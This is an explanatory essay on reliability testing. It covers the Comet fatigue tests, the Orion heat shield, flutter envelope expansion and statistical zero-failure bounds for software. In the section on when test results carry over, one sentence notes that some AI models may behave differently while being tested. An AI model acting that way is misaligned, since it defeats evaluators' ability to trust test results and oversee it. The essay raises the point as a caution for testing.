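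Engineers use highly accelerated life testing (HALT) to find a design's weak points, not to estimate its lifetime. They take a few prototypes and raise the stress in steps, typically with cold, heat, rapid swings between the two, vibration, and finally vibration and temperature swings together. After each step they check whether the unit still works. They record the stress level at which it stops working but recovers and the level at which it fails permanently, then strengthen the weak part and continue testing.

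Deciding which failures matter is difficult. Suppose a unit meant for use up to 60 °C stops at 85 °C because of one capacitor. A better capacitor costs little and also helps units that happen to get a weak one. If the unit stops at 140 °C because its case softens, a tougher case may be a waste of money. Highly accelerated life testing (HALT) is good at finding weak points early, but it gives no failure rate to compare with a target such as 10⁻⁷ per hour.

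### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, which entered service in May 1952, was the first jet airliner. It cruised about twice as high as other airliners, and the difference in air pressure between the inside and outside of its cabin was about 50 per cent greater than usual. In early 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, killing 56 people. The official inquiry report, *Civil Aircraft Accident* (Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, 1955), concluded that metal fatigue had burst the cabin of the first. The same explanation seemed to fit the second, although investigators had little of its wreckage to examine.

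British rules required a proof test of the Comet's cabin at one and a third times the working pressure, but de Havilland tested it at twice the working pressure. The company believed that a cabin that survived this undamaged would not fail from fatigue at normal pressure, and the certifying authority agreed. By 1953 engineers had begun to doubt such reasoning, so de Havilland took the front section of cabin from its earlier tests and repeatedly applied the working pressure. The skin failed at the corner of a window after 18,000 applications. A Comet was expected to make about 10,000 flights in its life, and none had yet made many more than 800.

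A Comet broke up near Elba on 10 January 1954. Engineers had proof-tested its cabin 60 days earlier, after a door repair, at a third above working pressure, and it had held. The airline stopped flying its Comets while a committee looked for the cause. The committee thought fire was most likely, and de Havilland's designers still believed the 18,000 test loadings had removed any doubt about the cabin. Flights resumed on 23 March with many modifications, none of them meant to prevent fatigue in the cabin. Another Comet broke up near Naples 16 days after flights resumed.

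Government researchers at Farnborough then put a whole Comet in a water tank. They pumped water in and out of the cabin to imitate the pressure changes of each flight, while hydraulic rams flexed the wings. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it splits without exploding and leaves the evidence intact. According to a newsreel commentary held by Learning on Screen, five minutes of testing simulated three hours of flying. The cabin failed at a window corner after 1,830 simulated flights, on top of 1,230 real ones.

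| Cabin | Highest pressure before the failure | Pressurisations before it failed |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | 2 × working pressure | 18,000 |
| Comet in the Farnborough tank | 1⅓ × working pressure | 3,060 |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1⅓ × working pressure | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | Less than 2 × working pressure | 900 |

The overload had probably lengthened the test section's life. Stress concentrates at the corners of openings, and the Comet's windows were squarish. Investigators at Farnborough estimated from measurements that, at normal pressure, the stress at the edge of a window corner was about two-thirds of the metal's breaking strength. De Havilland had calculated an average of 43 per cent over two or three inches of skin and had relied on its tests to account for higher local stresses.

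If stress rose in proportion to pressure, doubling the pressure would put the stress at the edge about 30 per cent above breaking strength. The metal there stretched permanently instead of tearing. When the pressure was released, the surrounding skin sprang back and compressed the stretched metal. Each later pressurisation had to undo this compression first, so the peak stress at the corner was lower. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* calls this cold-working and notes that no Comet in service had undergone it.

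The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation inquiry was more cautious. It called the overload at least a partial explanation, though nobody could prove this directly. It also heard that de Havilland's chief structural engineer had known an overload might prolong a specimen's life, but had judged that 18,000 cycles left an ample margin. The inquiry found his judgement reasonable given what engineers then knew. That may be fair as a finding about blame, but his inference was weak because nobody had measured the effect of the overload, so he could not know whether the margin was large enough to cover it.

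### The Orion heat shield

NASA's Orion capsule returns from the Moon at nearly 35 times the speed of sound. Its heat shield has an outer layer of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away gradually, taking heat with it. On Artemis I, an uncrewed flight around the Moon in 2022, pieces of the charred layer broke off instead. The NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that this happened in more than 100 places and listed the heat shield among the problems that posed significant risks to the crew of the next flight.

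In December 2024 NASA announced why Orion's heat shield had cracked. The capsule had dipped into the atmosphere, skipped back out and then entered again. Between the dips the heating eased, but the Avcoat heat shield material stayed hot enough to produce gas. Most of the Avcoat was not permeable, so the gas could not escape, and the pressure cracked the charred layer. NASA had tested this skip on the ground before the flight, but at much higher heating rates than the capsule experienced. At those rates a porous char formed and let the gas out, so no cracks appeared.

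The evidence for this explanation was good. Engineers examined about 200 samples from the shield and found that the few permeable areas had not cracked. They ran 121 tests and improved a facility that blasts specimens with very hot gas. Once the facility could reproduce the heating measured in flight, the cracks appeared. They also tested a block that was permeable in only one part. A separate team reviewed the investigation for three months and agreed with its finding about the cause.

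Artemis II, which would carry four astronauts, had a heat shield even less permeable than Artemis I's, according to Fortune (2026). NASA kept the shield but changed the re-entry path so that the capsule would skip less and avoid the long lull in heating. The new path limited how far the capsule could fly after entering the atmosphere, which cut about half of each launch window, according to an official quoted by The Space Review.

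Charles Camarda, a former astronaut who had also worked as a NASA research scientist for two decades, spent months warning the agency's leaders about the shield. AccuWeather quotes him as saying that NASA could have solved the problem long before and kept "kicking the can down the road". Scientific American reports that NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, expressed "full confidence" in the shield in January 2026.

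As with the Challenger O-rings, NASA was preparing to fly with a part, the heat shield, that had not behaved as designed. This time its engineers could make the damage appear or disappear by changing the heating or the material, which nobody had managed with the O-rings. The weak point was the remedy, a new re-entry path. National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test* points out that NASA did not send another capsule through a real re-entry first. The first test of a complete shield on the new path therefore had people on board.

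Artemis II landed safely on 10 April 2026. In *Artemis 2's heat shield seems to have aced its trial by fire*, its commander, Reid Wiseman, recounts seeing a little loss of char near the edge of the heat shield. NASA's initial inspections found fewer and smaller areas of char loss than on Artemis I, in line with the ground tests. In October, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. *À 2 200 °C au retour, le bouclier d'Orion séparait les astronautes* (Lausson, 2026) reports nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I.

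The match with the ground tests is better evidence than the safe landing, because Artemis I would have brought a crew home safely too. The second shield was less permeable than the first, so the new path is the likely reason for the improvement. But a single flight cannot show that a dangerous failure is rare, so it does not prove that Camarda was wrong about the risk. NASA is also making later shields from more permeable Avcoat, so the Artemis II result only partly applies to them.

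### When a test result carries over

De Havilland and NASA both tested under harsher conditions than those in service, but still missed the failure that mattered. Even a severe test can miss a failure if the test article, or what engineers do to it, differs from service in a way that affects that failure.

A test article and the parts around it need the same construction as the product. De Havilland closed the open end of its cabin section with a stiff bulkhead, which stood rather near the windows. The inquiry's technical assessors could not say whether this made the section stronger or weaker. De Havilland also tested single window panels on a rigid steel box, which held their edges differently from the way a real cabin would.

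A test article's history also matters. From July 1956, British rules required manufacturers to run fatigue tests on a complete pressure cabin that they had not already used for strength tests. The inquiry had expected manufacturers to need two cabins, one for each kind of test.

Test loads have to match real loads in order, duration and rate of change, as well as size. Orion's ground tests applied plenty of heat but did not reproduce the slower heating between the capsule's two dips into the atmosphere. Engineers can at least assume that metal and Avcoat, the heat shield material, behave the same whether or not they are being tested, which is not true of some AI models.

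Even a test that closely imitates service may make the article fail differently than it would in service, so investigators compare the parts broken in the test with those from the accident. After the tank test, an Italian fishing boat trawled up a piece of the Elba aircraft's cabin roof. Like the cabin in the tank, it showed fatigue at the corner of an opening. This match was much stronger evidence than the cycle counts that the test had reproduced the failure in the accident.

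Finally, the inquiry heard that highly stressed structures built to the same drawings could differ in fatigue life by a factor of at least nine. If de Havilland's test section had been new, complete and correctly loaded, and had still lasted 18,000 flights, it could have been among the strongest of its kind. The weakest Comets might then have lasted only 2,000 flights (18,000 / 9), a fifth of the planned life. The actual ratio, 18,000 flights to 900, was 20 to one, which suggests that variation was not the whole explanation.

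No test meets all these conditions. The Farnborough tank left out engine vibration, rough airflow and the loads of take-off and landing. All of these add to fatigue, so the researchers knew a real cabin would last fewer flights than the one in the tank. One of them suggested about 2,500 instead of 3,060. An imperfect test can still be useful when engineers know whether its errors make the product look better or worse than it is. De Havilland's overload and NASA's extra heat both made the product look better than it was, though it would have been natural to assume the opposite.

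## Expanding the operating envelope step by step

Some failures appear only when a complete aircraft flies fast, because they depend on the structure, the air and the controls acting together. Engineers can't test for these by flying a crewed aircraft until it breaks, the way Boeing bent the 777's wings on the ground until they broke. Instead they gradually expand the aircraft's operating envelope, the range of conditions in which it may fly. They start in conditions where they expect a wide safety margin, take measurements, and use them to decide whether a slightly harsher condition is safe. Engineers use this procedure to test for flutter, a vibration that can destroy a wing within seconds.

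### What flutter is

A wing can vibrate in several natural ways, or modes, such as bending up and down or twisting. At low speed, the air helps these vibrations die away. At higher speed, two modes can synchronize, so that the wing twists as it bends and the air pushes it further in the direction it is already moving. The vibration then takes energy from the airflow and grows.

Engineers measure how quickly a vibration dies away by its damping ratio, ζ. When ζ is small, each swing is about e^(−2πζ) times the size of the one before. At a damping ratio of 0.03, or 3 per cent, each swing is 17 per cent smaller than the last. At zero, the vibration stays the same size and flutter begins. At −3 per cent, a wing vibrating ten times a second would, unless it broke first, swing 6.6 times as far after one second and 43 times as far after two.

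### A flutter campaign

Early test pilots simply flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to see whether it held together. *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing* (Kehoe, 1995) traces the first formal alternative to Germany in 1935, when von Schlippe shook aircraft in flight at gradually higher speeds and plotted how strongly they responded. A modern campaign has seven steps:

1. Engineers build a mathematical model of the structure and airflow, and calculate how the frequency and damping of each mode should change with speed.
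2. They vibrate the real aircraft on the ground, measure its natural frequencies and compare them with the model's.
3. A pilot flies at a speed well below the predicted onset of flutter.
4. The pilot or an onboard device excites the structure, for example with a sharp movement of the controls, a vibrating vane or a small rocket.
5. Engineers in a control room measure the frequency and damping of the response.
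6. They compare the results with the model and with earlier test points, and estimate the damping at the next speed.
7. They clear the pilot to fly at that speed, or stop.

The excitation has to be strong enough to stand out from the background. Engineers testing the B-58 bomber needed at least three to four times as much as ordinary turbulence provided. The tests add up quickly, and the F-14 fighter needed 489 vibration sweeps to clear its basic envelope. Kehoe considers the acceleration between test points the most critical part, because engineers were then relying on experience and the raw signals, without calculating the damping.

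The danger to the structure generally rises as the campaign goes on. Hashii and Thompson's *Best Practices for Training the Structures Flight Test Engineer* surveyed 26 serious flight-test accidents and found that none with a structural cause had happened in an aircraft's first 40 flights. The survey doesn't count flights that ended safely, so it can't give accident rates, but the pattern is what one would expect from the procedure. Test organisations nevertheless tend to train the first-flight team most thoroughly. Engineers who join later, when the aircraft is nearing its limits, may get only a slide presentation and a couple of supervised flights.

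### Extrapolating the damping

Suppose engineers measure the damping of two aircraft at four speeds and get the same results for both. They will allow the next test only if they expect damping of at least 2 per cent.

| Airspeed (knots) | Damping of aircraft A | Damping of aircraft B |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 6% | 6% |
| 320 | 5% | 5% |
| 340 | 4% | 4% |
| 360 | 3% | 3% |
| 368 | 2.6% | 0% |
| 380 | 2% | Flutter has already begun |

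The first four measurements lie on a straight line:

damping (%) = 6 − 0.05 × (airspeed − 300)

The line gives 2 per cent damping at 380 knots and zero at 420, so the engineers clear both pilots to 380. Aircraft A behaves as predicted. Aircraft B starts to flutter at 368 knots, while its pilot is still accelerating. If the engineers had used 5-knot steps, they would have measured about 1 per cent at 365 knots, where they expected 2.75, and stopped. But even 5-knot steps could have missed a drop that took only 3 knots.

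As an aircraft flies faster, the damping of its vibrations can fall gradually or suddenly. When the Air Force tested a KC-135 tanker with upturned wingtips, two vibration modes gradually coupled, and engineers saw the damping fall in time to stop the test. On an F-16 carrying a particular load of weapons and fuel tanks, a straight-line extrapolation closely predicted the onset of vibration. Engineers could check the prediction safely because the vibration stopped growing at a limited size. Kehoe doubts that the same techniques could give enough warning of a sudden drop, and notes that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots of airspeed.

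Frequencies can give an earlier warning than damping. In 1964 Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed a "flutter margin", F, for two modes with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂ and decay rates β₁ and β₂. Their formula simplifies to:

F = β₁β₂ × {[(ω₂² − ω₁²)/(β₁ + β₂)]² + 2(ω₁² + ω₂²) + (β₁ + β₂)²}

Everything inside the curly brackets is positive, so F reaches zero only when one of the decay rates does. F also shrinks as the two frequencies approach each other. Suppose the frequencies are 10 and 20 radians per second and both decay rates are 0.5, which makes F about 22,750. At a higher speed the frequencies are 13 and 18, and the decay rates have risen to 0.6 and 0.8. F has fallen by 72 per cent, to about 6,360, even though both vibrations now die away faster.

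### The 15 per cent margin

American and European rules require a large aircraft to be free from flutter up to 15 per cent above its design dive speed, which is itself higher than any speed it should reach in normal service. An aircraft with a dive speed of 400 knots must be free from flutter up to 460. The pressure of the oncoming air rises with the square of the speed, so it is 32 per cent higher at 460 knots than at 400. The margin allows for errors in the model, differences between individual aircraft, and pilots who accidentally fly too fast.

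Test pilots fly no faster than the dive speed, so designers have to cover this margin with calculations and wind-tunnel models. The rules also require flight tests to show that damping does not fall steeply near the dive speed. This helps, but it would not catch every case. If aircraft B had a dive speed of 360 knots, its flight tests would show damping declining gently to 3 per cent. Designers could learn only from the calculations that it would flutter at 368 knots, well short of the required 414.

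### A wing flown to destruction

Flight tests seldom show how accurate a flutter prediction was, because engineers try to stop before the aircraft flutters. NASA avoided this problem with the Aerostructures Test Wing, a 1.2 kg wing, 46 cm long, made mainly of fibreglass and foam. Engineers designed it to flutter at speeds an F-15 fighter could easily reach, and mounted it horizontally on a test fixture beneath the fighter's fuselage. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* (Lind, 2003) used the results to compare five prediction methods.

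Engineers took the wing through 21 test points over four flights. At each point, they recorded its response to turbulence for 30 seconds, then vibrated it for another 60 with small electrically driven patches. On the last flight, flutter destroyed the wing at Mach 0.83 (83 per cent of the speed of sound) and 10,000 feet. Its equivalent airspeed was about 460 knots, meaning the air pressed on the wing as hard as it would at 460 knots at sea level.

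Lind first used each method to predict the flutter speed at each of six Mach numbers, with data from three altitudes for each prediction. The table gives the errors at three of those Mach numbers. A plus sign means the method overestimated the flutter speed, which is the dangerous kind of error.

| Method | What it uses | Mach 0.55 | Mach 0.65 | Mach 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damping extrapolation | A curve through the measured damping | +0.6% | No valid answer | +1.3% |
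| Envelope function | The overall shape of the dying vibration | +10.9% | No valid answer | +1.5% |
| Flutter margin | The frequencies and damping of two modes | No valid answer | No valid answer | −0.1% |
| Turbulence model | A statistical model of the response to turbulence | −10.5% | +283% | +1.7% |
| Flutterometer | A physical model, with an allowance for its mismatch with flight data | −1.2% | −1.1% | −2.2% |

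The four methods based only on flight data did badly at low speeds, partly because the measurements were poor. The excitation often produced too little response in the bending mode, and only 15 of the 21 points gave a usable damping estimate. The flutter margin method also had little useful information, because the two frequencies stayed apart until the wing was very close to flutter. Near Mach 0.8 all five methods came within about 2 per cent, but three of them predicted too high, which is the dangerous direction.

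The flutterometer's errors were small and on the safe side at all six Mach numbers, but the wing actually fluttered only near Mach 0.8. Lind had to estimate the "true" flutter speeds at lower Mach numbers partly from a model. This may make the flutterometer look more accurate than it is, because the flutterometer also relies on a model.

In a second comparison, Lind added the test points one by one, as a real campaign would, and predicted the flutter speed at 10,000 feet. Below about 350 knots the data showed no trend towards instability, and the methods based on flight data gave scattered answers or none. Above that speed these methods converged on 460 knots. The flutterometer gave a low estimate almost immediately, and it never improved. Lind suggests relying on the flutterometer at first and on the flight data nearer to flutter. This is sensible for a wing that loses its damping over roughly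 100 knots, as this one did, but if the damping drops suddenly, testers might never get the later data.

### Flying past flutter

Light, flexible wings save fuel but flutter at lower speeds. NASA and the US Air Force used the X-56A, a remotely piloted flying wing with a span of 8.5 metres, to study whether a control system could suppress flutter by moving the flaps. *Flying Beyond Flutter with the X-56A Aircraft* (Schaefer, Suh and colleagues, 2023) reports that the X-56A's main flutter mode combined pitching of the whole aircraft with bending of its wings.

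Over 31 flights, NASA raised the aircraft's speed from 60 to 120 knots. The team used 10-knot steps until it was within 10 knots of the predicted flutter speed, then 5-knot steps. It continued only if the damping ratio was above 0.04 with the control system on. The team calculated the flutter margin during the tests. Early predictions of the flutter speed were well off, but those made from 10 knots away were accurate to within 1 knot. Without active control, flutter began at 111 knots with little fuel and 114 knots with plenty.

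To confirm that the control system was suppressing flutter, engineers briefly switched it off. They gave the outer flaps a quick jolt, froze all the control surfaces and let the aircraft vibrate for one cycle before the system took over again. They gradually lengthened the pause to three or four cycles. At about 2 knots above the speed at which flutter began, the vibration was nearing the test limits by the third cycle, so they took these tests no further.

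The X-56A could fly at 120 knots only while its sensors, software and flaps kept working. The control system also made the aircraft rock slightly, because the flap actuators did not respond to very small commands and corrected the movement only once it was large enough.

### The X-59 in 2026

NASA's X-59, which Lockheed Martin built to fly faster than sound without a loud boom, spent much of 2026 in envelope expansion. By 28 April it had made nine flights and reached about Mach 0.95, according to Lockheed Martin's *X-59 is Soaring Through Envelope Expansion* (2026). It passed the speed of sound on 5 June and a week later reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet, the speed and altitude for its research flights. By October it had reached Mach 1.53 (NASA, 2026), close to its planned maximum of Mach 1.6.

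The pilots vibrated the aircraft's structure in flight to check its flutter margins. After 25 flights, NASA (2026) reported no unexpected instability or excessive vibration. Engineers used a simulation running alongside each flight to check the predictions as the data came in, and the loads, handling and stability margins closely matched them. These results make the model more credible, but they can't test its predictions for speeds the aircraft hasn't reached.

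The team's project manager, Cathy Bahm, explains in Newswav's *NASA’s X-59 Advances Flight Testing Across All Speeds And Altitudes* that the priority was to go "as high and fast as we could" to investigate the riskier part of the envelope. The pilots then flew lower and slower while engineers studied the findings, so the tests did not progress steadily from slow to fast. Flying high and fast is not the harshest condition in every respect, because the air is thin at high altitude. Air presses on an aircraft more than twice as hard at Mach 0.9 and 20,000 feet as it does at Mach 1.4 and 55,000 feet, where it presses about as hard as it would at 280 knots at sea level.

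### The four premises of envelope expansion

A successful test point supports the next one only if four things are true:

1. Engineers can order the conditions by severity.
2. The system's behaviour changes smoothly between test points.
3. A warning that engineers can measure comes before the failure.
4. They can stop the test in time.

Companies that gradually allow driverless cars to operate in worse weather rely on the same premises as aircraft testing. Anyone who wants to expand the use of an AI model step by step has to ask whether those premises also hold for AI.

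Ordering tests by airspeed can mislead, as the Lockheed Electra shows. The Electra, a four-engined propeller airliner, passed its flutter tests and entered service in January 1959. Two then broke up in the air, over Texas in September 1959 and over Indiana in March 1960, killing 97 people. A spinning propeller acts as a gyroscope, and if its mounting is too flexible, the hub can wobble in a circle. On an undamaged Electra, the wobble died away. Investigators concluded that a weakened engine mounting had probably allowed the wobble to grow and its frequency to fall until it matched a natural frequency of the wing, which then tore off.

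The flight tests had gone to high speeds only with sound mountings, but an Electra with a damaged mounting was in greater danger at a lower speed. Lockheed strengthened the mountings, and the rules now require designers to check for propeller whirl, including after a single failure in the supporting structure.

Damping does not always change smoothly as airspeed rises. Below 350 knots, the Aerostructures Test Wing's damping gave no sign of the coming instability, so the early test points were of little use for predicting the later ones. In 1941, American engineers used von Schlippe's method on a Cessna AT-8, and Kehoe judges from their plot that they avoided destructive flutter "by the narrowest of margins". Smaller steps reduce this risk, but a good model may help more, because it can show where two modes are likely to meet.

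A test can also miss a warning that is present if it excites the structure too weakly. Weak excitation usually makes damping look lower than it is, which is a safe mistake, but it can also fail to set off the dangerous mode at all. In 1986 a Transavia PL12, a small Australian aircraft, went through flutter tests without trouble. When it later flew in rough weather, its rudder and tail boom shook violently because the air excited them more strongly than the tests had. In a test in the 1950s, engineers excited an aircraft's tail fin by moving the rudder and saw nothing wrong. When they then excited it with small rockets at a speed 5 knots lower, the fin fluttered, which meant the earlier test had already been above the flutter speed.

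Stopping in time is easy when a problem develops slowly. On the X-59's second flight, in March 2026, the pilot returned to base after 9 minutes because of a warning light. Aviation Week's *NASA’s X-59 Returns To Flight After False Positive Cockpit Warning* reports that it was a false alarm and that the aircraft flew again six days later. Flutter can leave much less time to stop. Engineers got their last damping estimate for the Aerostructures Test Wing at Mach 0.82, and the wing broke up at Mach 0.83, about 6 knots faster.

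On the X-56A, engineers dealt with this by limiting each pause in advance and having the control system take over again without waiting for a pilot to notice the vibration. But a campaign also needs a safe first step, and the X-56A was least stable in pitch at takeoff, when its fuel tank was full. Lockheed Martin had earlier flown a nearly identical aircraft successfully with stiff wings, but lost it on the first takeoff with flexible ones.

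## How much failure-free testing supports how strong a claim

Envelope expansion depends on gradual changes and early warnings, and software often provides neither. Ariane 5's inertial units, for example, worked normally until they shut down. Engineers testing such a system have no equivalent of damping to plot against airspeed, but they can run it for a long time in realistic conditions and count the failures. If there are none, they can calculate how high the failure rate might still be.

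### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. Under the exponential model, the chance that it survives a test of T hours is e^(−λT). A system with a high failure rate would probably have failed during the test, so a test without failures is evidence that the rate is low. To turn this into a limit, engineers choose a confidence level C, such as 95 per cent, and find the failure rate at which a failure-free test would have had a probability of only 1 − C:

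e^(−λT) = 1 − C

λ = −ln(1 − C) / T

After a failure-free test of length T, testers can claim with confidence C that the true failure rate is no higher than −ln(1 − C)/T. At 95 per cent confidence, −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so the limit is almost exactly 3/T, which statisticians call the rule of three. At 99 per cent, the limit is 4.6/T.

| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Failure-free hours for 99% confidence |
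|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ per hour | 3,000 (4 months) | 4,600 (6 months) |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million (340 years) | 4.6 million (530 years) |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion (340,000 years) | 4.6 billion (530,000 years) |

Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent takes about 50 per cent more failure-free testing, while claiming a failure rate ten times lower at the same confidence takes ten times as much.

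For systems that act only on demand, such as one that shuts down a reactor in an emergency, engineers count demands instead of hours. If a system handles n demands without failure, the upper limit on its probability of failure per demand is about 3/n. Drug-safety specialists apply the same rule to patients, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If none of the 600 people in a trial has a particular side effect, the upper limit on its frequency is 3/600, or one in 200.

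The 95 per cent means that if the true failure rate were above the limit, at least 95 out of 100 such tests would produce a failure. It is not the probability that this system's failure rate is below the limit, which also depends on what else the engineers know about the system. Passing a test of T hours also doesn't mean that failures are at least T hours apart, because a system that fails on average once every T hours still has a 37 per cent chance of passing.

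Testing can show that a system meets a modest reliability target. At Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, the software that shuts down the reactor was allowed to fail up to once in 1,000 demands, because a separate hard-wired system backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that statistical testing eventually demonstrated with high confidence that the software met this target.

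A test can continue after a failure if nobody changes the system, but each failure increases the number of demands needed to support the same claim. For 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 1,000, a test needs 4,602 demands if there are no failures, 6,635 if there is one and 18,778 if there are nine, according to *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), a manual for suppliers to the European Space Agency.

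### Life testing for a one-in-a-billion claim

In 1993 Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long it would take to test the most critical computers. They considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ during a 10-hour mission. That is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tenth of the FAA's limit for a catastrophic condition. The mean time to failure is:

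10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing n copies at once divides the expected time to the first failure by n, so 10 copies would take about 114,000 years and 10,000 copies would take 114 years. Fault-tolerant computers of this kind were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

Even after 114 years, the testers could expect only one failure, which is too few to estimate a rate well. By the rule of three, 95 per cent confidence would require 3 × 10¹⁰ hours without a failure, or about 340 years with the same 10,000 copies.

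### Test, repair and test again

When developers find a fault, they usually repair it and resume testing, and failures become rarer. A reliability growth model uses the record of these failures to estimate the current failure rate and predict how it will change.

The Jelinski-Moranda model, one of the earliest for software, assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each adds the same amount φ to the failure rate, and that every repair works. After i repairs the rate is:

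λ = (N − i)φ

A program with 20 faults, each adding 0.001 failures per hour, fails about every 50 hours at first. After 15 of the faults are repaired, it fails about every 200 hours. In practice nobody knows the number of faults or how much each adds to the failure rate, so analysts choose the values that best fit the observed failure times. The Littlewood-Verrall model treats the effect of each repair as uncertain and allows for repairs that make the program less reliable. No single model is always the most accurate, so Strigini and Littlewood recommend applying several to the same data and checking which has predicted the failures well so far.

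Butler and Finelli asked whether a growth model could make the one-in-a-billion claim affordable. They used data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In the one called A1, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to 0.00077 with six removed. They fitted a straight line to the logarithms of these probabilities, which implies that each repair makes failures about four times rarer. Their calculation then had three steps:

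1. A program that reads 10 inputs a second handles 360,000 in a 10-hour mission. To keep the mission's failure probability at 10⁻⁹, the probability per input must be no more than 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵.
2. The fitted line falls below this figure once developers have removed 23 bugs.
3. By then the program would fail on only one input in 1.07 × 10¹⁴, so at 10 inputs a second, finding the 23rd bug would take an average of 340,000 years.

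For the other five programs, finding the last bug that must be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These figures favor growth models by assuming that a trend across a handful of repairs continues while the failure probability falls by another 11 orders of magnitude.

Repairing bugs saves so little time because the last bug that matters causes failures only slightly more often than the target allows. Waiting for it to appear takes nearly as long as demonstrating the target directly. For A1, repairing bugs cuts the time by a factor of about three, from 1.14 million years to 340,000.

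The same pattern appears at much lower levels of reliability. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) analysed failures of a military-style command and control program. After 40 failures and repairs, the program had run for 6,380 seconds, about 22 times the estimated 289 seconds to the next failure. After 130 failures, it had run for 74,364 seconds, about 70 times the estimated 1,054 seconds to the next failure.

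Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. Littlewood and Strigini cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. Growth models generally assume that these setbacks average out, but in a safety-critical system one bad repair could do more harm than all the good ones prevented. Some nuclear assessors therefore treat any modified program as new and restart the count of failure-free demands at zero.

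### What a failure-free period predicts

The zero-failure bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but an operator may want to know the chance that the system will work throughout the next year. An assessor can calculate this with Bayesian inference, by stating a prior, which gives the probability of each possible failure rate before the test, and updating it with the test results.

Littlewood and Strigini first considered an assessor with almost no prior knowledge, who treats every failure rate as equally likely. After t₀ hours without failure, the updated probability density for the rate is t₀e^(−λt₀). To find the chance of another t hours without failure, the assessor averages e^(−λt) over all the possible rates:

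P(no failure for another t hours) = ∫ e^(−λt) × t₀e^(−λt₀) dλ = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving the next hour, a 91 per cent chance of surviving the next 100 hours, a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving the next million. A failure-free period of any length supports only even odds of another equally long one, so an assessor who wanted even odds of a billion hours without failure would first have to observe a billion failure-free hours.

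A 99 per cent confidence level can therefore sound more reassuring than it should. After the 4,602 successful demands in the earlier example, the corresponding calculation gives an 18 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 demands.

One objection is that nobody begins with such a prior. It gives as much weight to failure rates between 1,000 and 1,001 per hour as to those between zero and one, although no developer would submit a program that failed a thousand times an hour. Littlewood and Strigini agreed that it was unrealistic, and calculated what an assessor would need to believe instead. Suppose the assessor wants a 50 per cent chance that the system will run for a million hours without failure, but can test it for only 1,000. In one of their solutions, the assessor must believe before testing that this chance is 46 per cent. The successful test raises it to 50 per cent,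 so nearly all the confidence comes from the prior.

### The premises of the impossibility argument

Butler and Finelli and Littlewood and Strigini thus reached the same conclusion in the same year: no affordable test could establish a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour before a system entered service. Their argument has four premises:

1. Testers treat the system as a black box, which means that they judge it only by its outputs.
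2. The test inputs occur with the same frequencies and in the same combinations as in service.
3. The test oracle, whatever decides whether each output was correct, never misses a failure.
4. The system, including its chance of failing, stays the same.

Failure-free testing supports the strongest claim when it uses realistic inputs, an oracle that detects every failure and a system that doesn't change. Without these conditions, the same number of hours supports a weaker claim or none at all. To support a stronger claim in the same time, testers need evidence from beyond black-box testing or a faster way to test.

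Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the distribution of inputs in testing must be identical to the distribution in service, not just similar. For example, a particular combination of inputs switches some critical software into a maintenance mode, in which it does not do its normal job. The supplier's operating records probably don't include this mode. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends that combination, the software will fail, however many failure-free hours the records contain.

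Small mismatches between test inputs and service inputs matter more as the claim becomes stronger. Suppose one in a million service inputs is of a kind the test never included, and the program always fails on that kind. The failure probability is then at least 10⁻⁶ per input. This barely affects a claim of 10⁻³, but it rules out a claim of 10⁻⁹, and more testing with the same kinds of input will not reveal the problem.

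Testers can also overlook part of the environment. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a developer who had tried to keep a program from depending on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that it didn't. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

**The test oracle.** If an oracle detects only a fraction O of failures, the zero-failure bound becomes:

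λ = −ln(1 − C) / (O × T)

An oracle that catches half the failures therefore doubles the necessary test time. But this formula assumes that the oracle is equally likely to detect every kind of failure. An oracle based on the same mistaken requirement as the program would accept the resulting errors every time. Medical researchers have a similar problem, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly a trial checked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero.

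A system's chance of failure can change even if nobody modifies it. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) imagine a program that adds one to a 16-bit counter every time it runs. It can give 65,535 correct results and then fail on the next run, when the counter returns to zero. Another imaginary program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run without trouble for about 35,000 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. The day before it failed, the rule of three would give 95 per cent confidence that its failure rate was below one per 11,700 hours.

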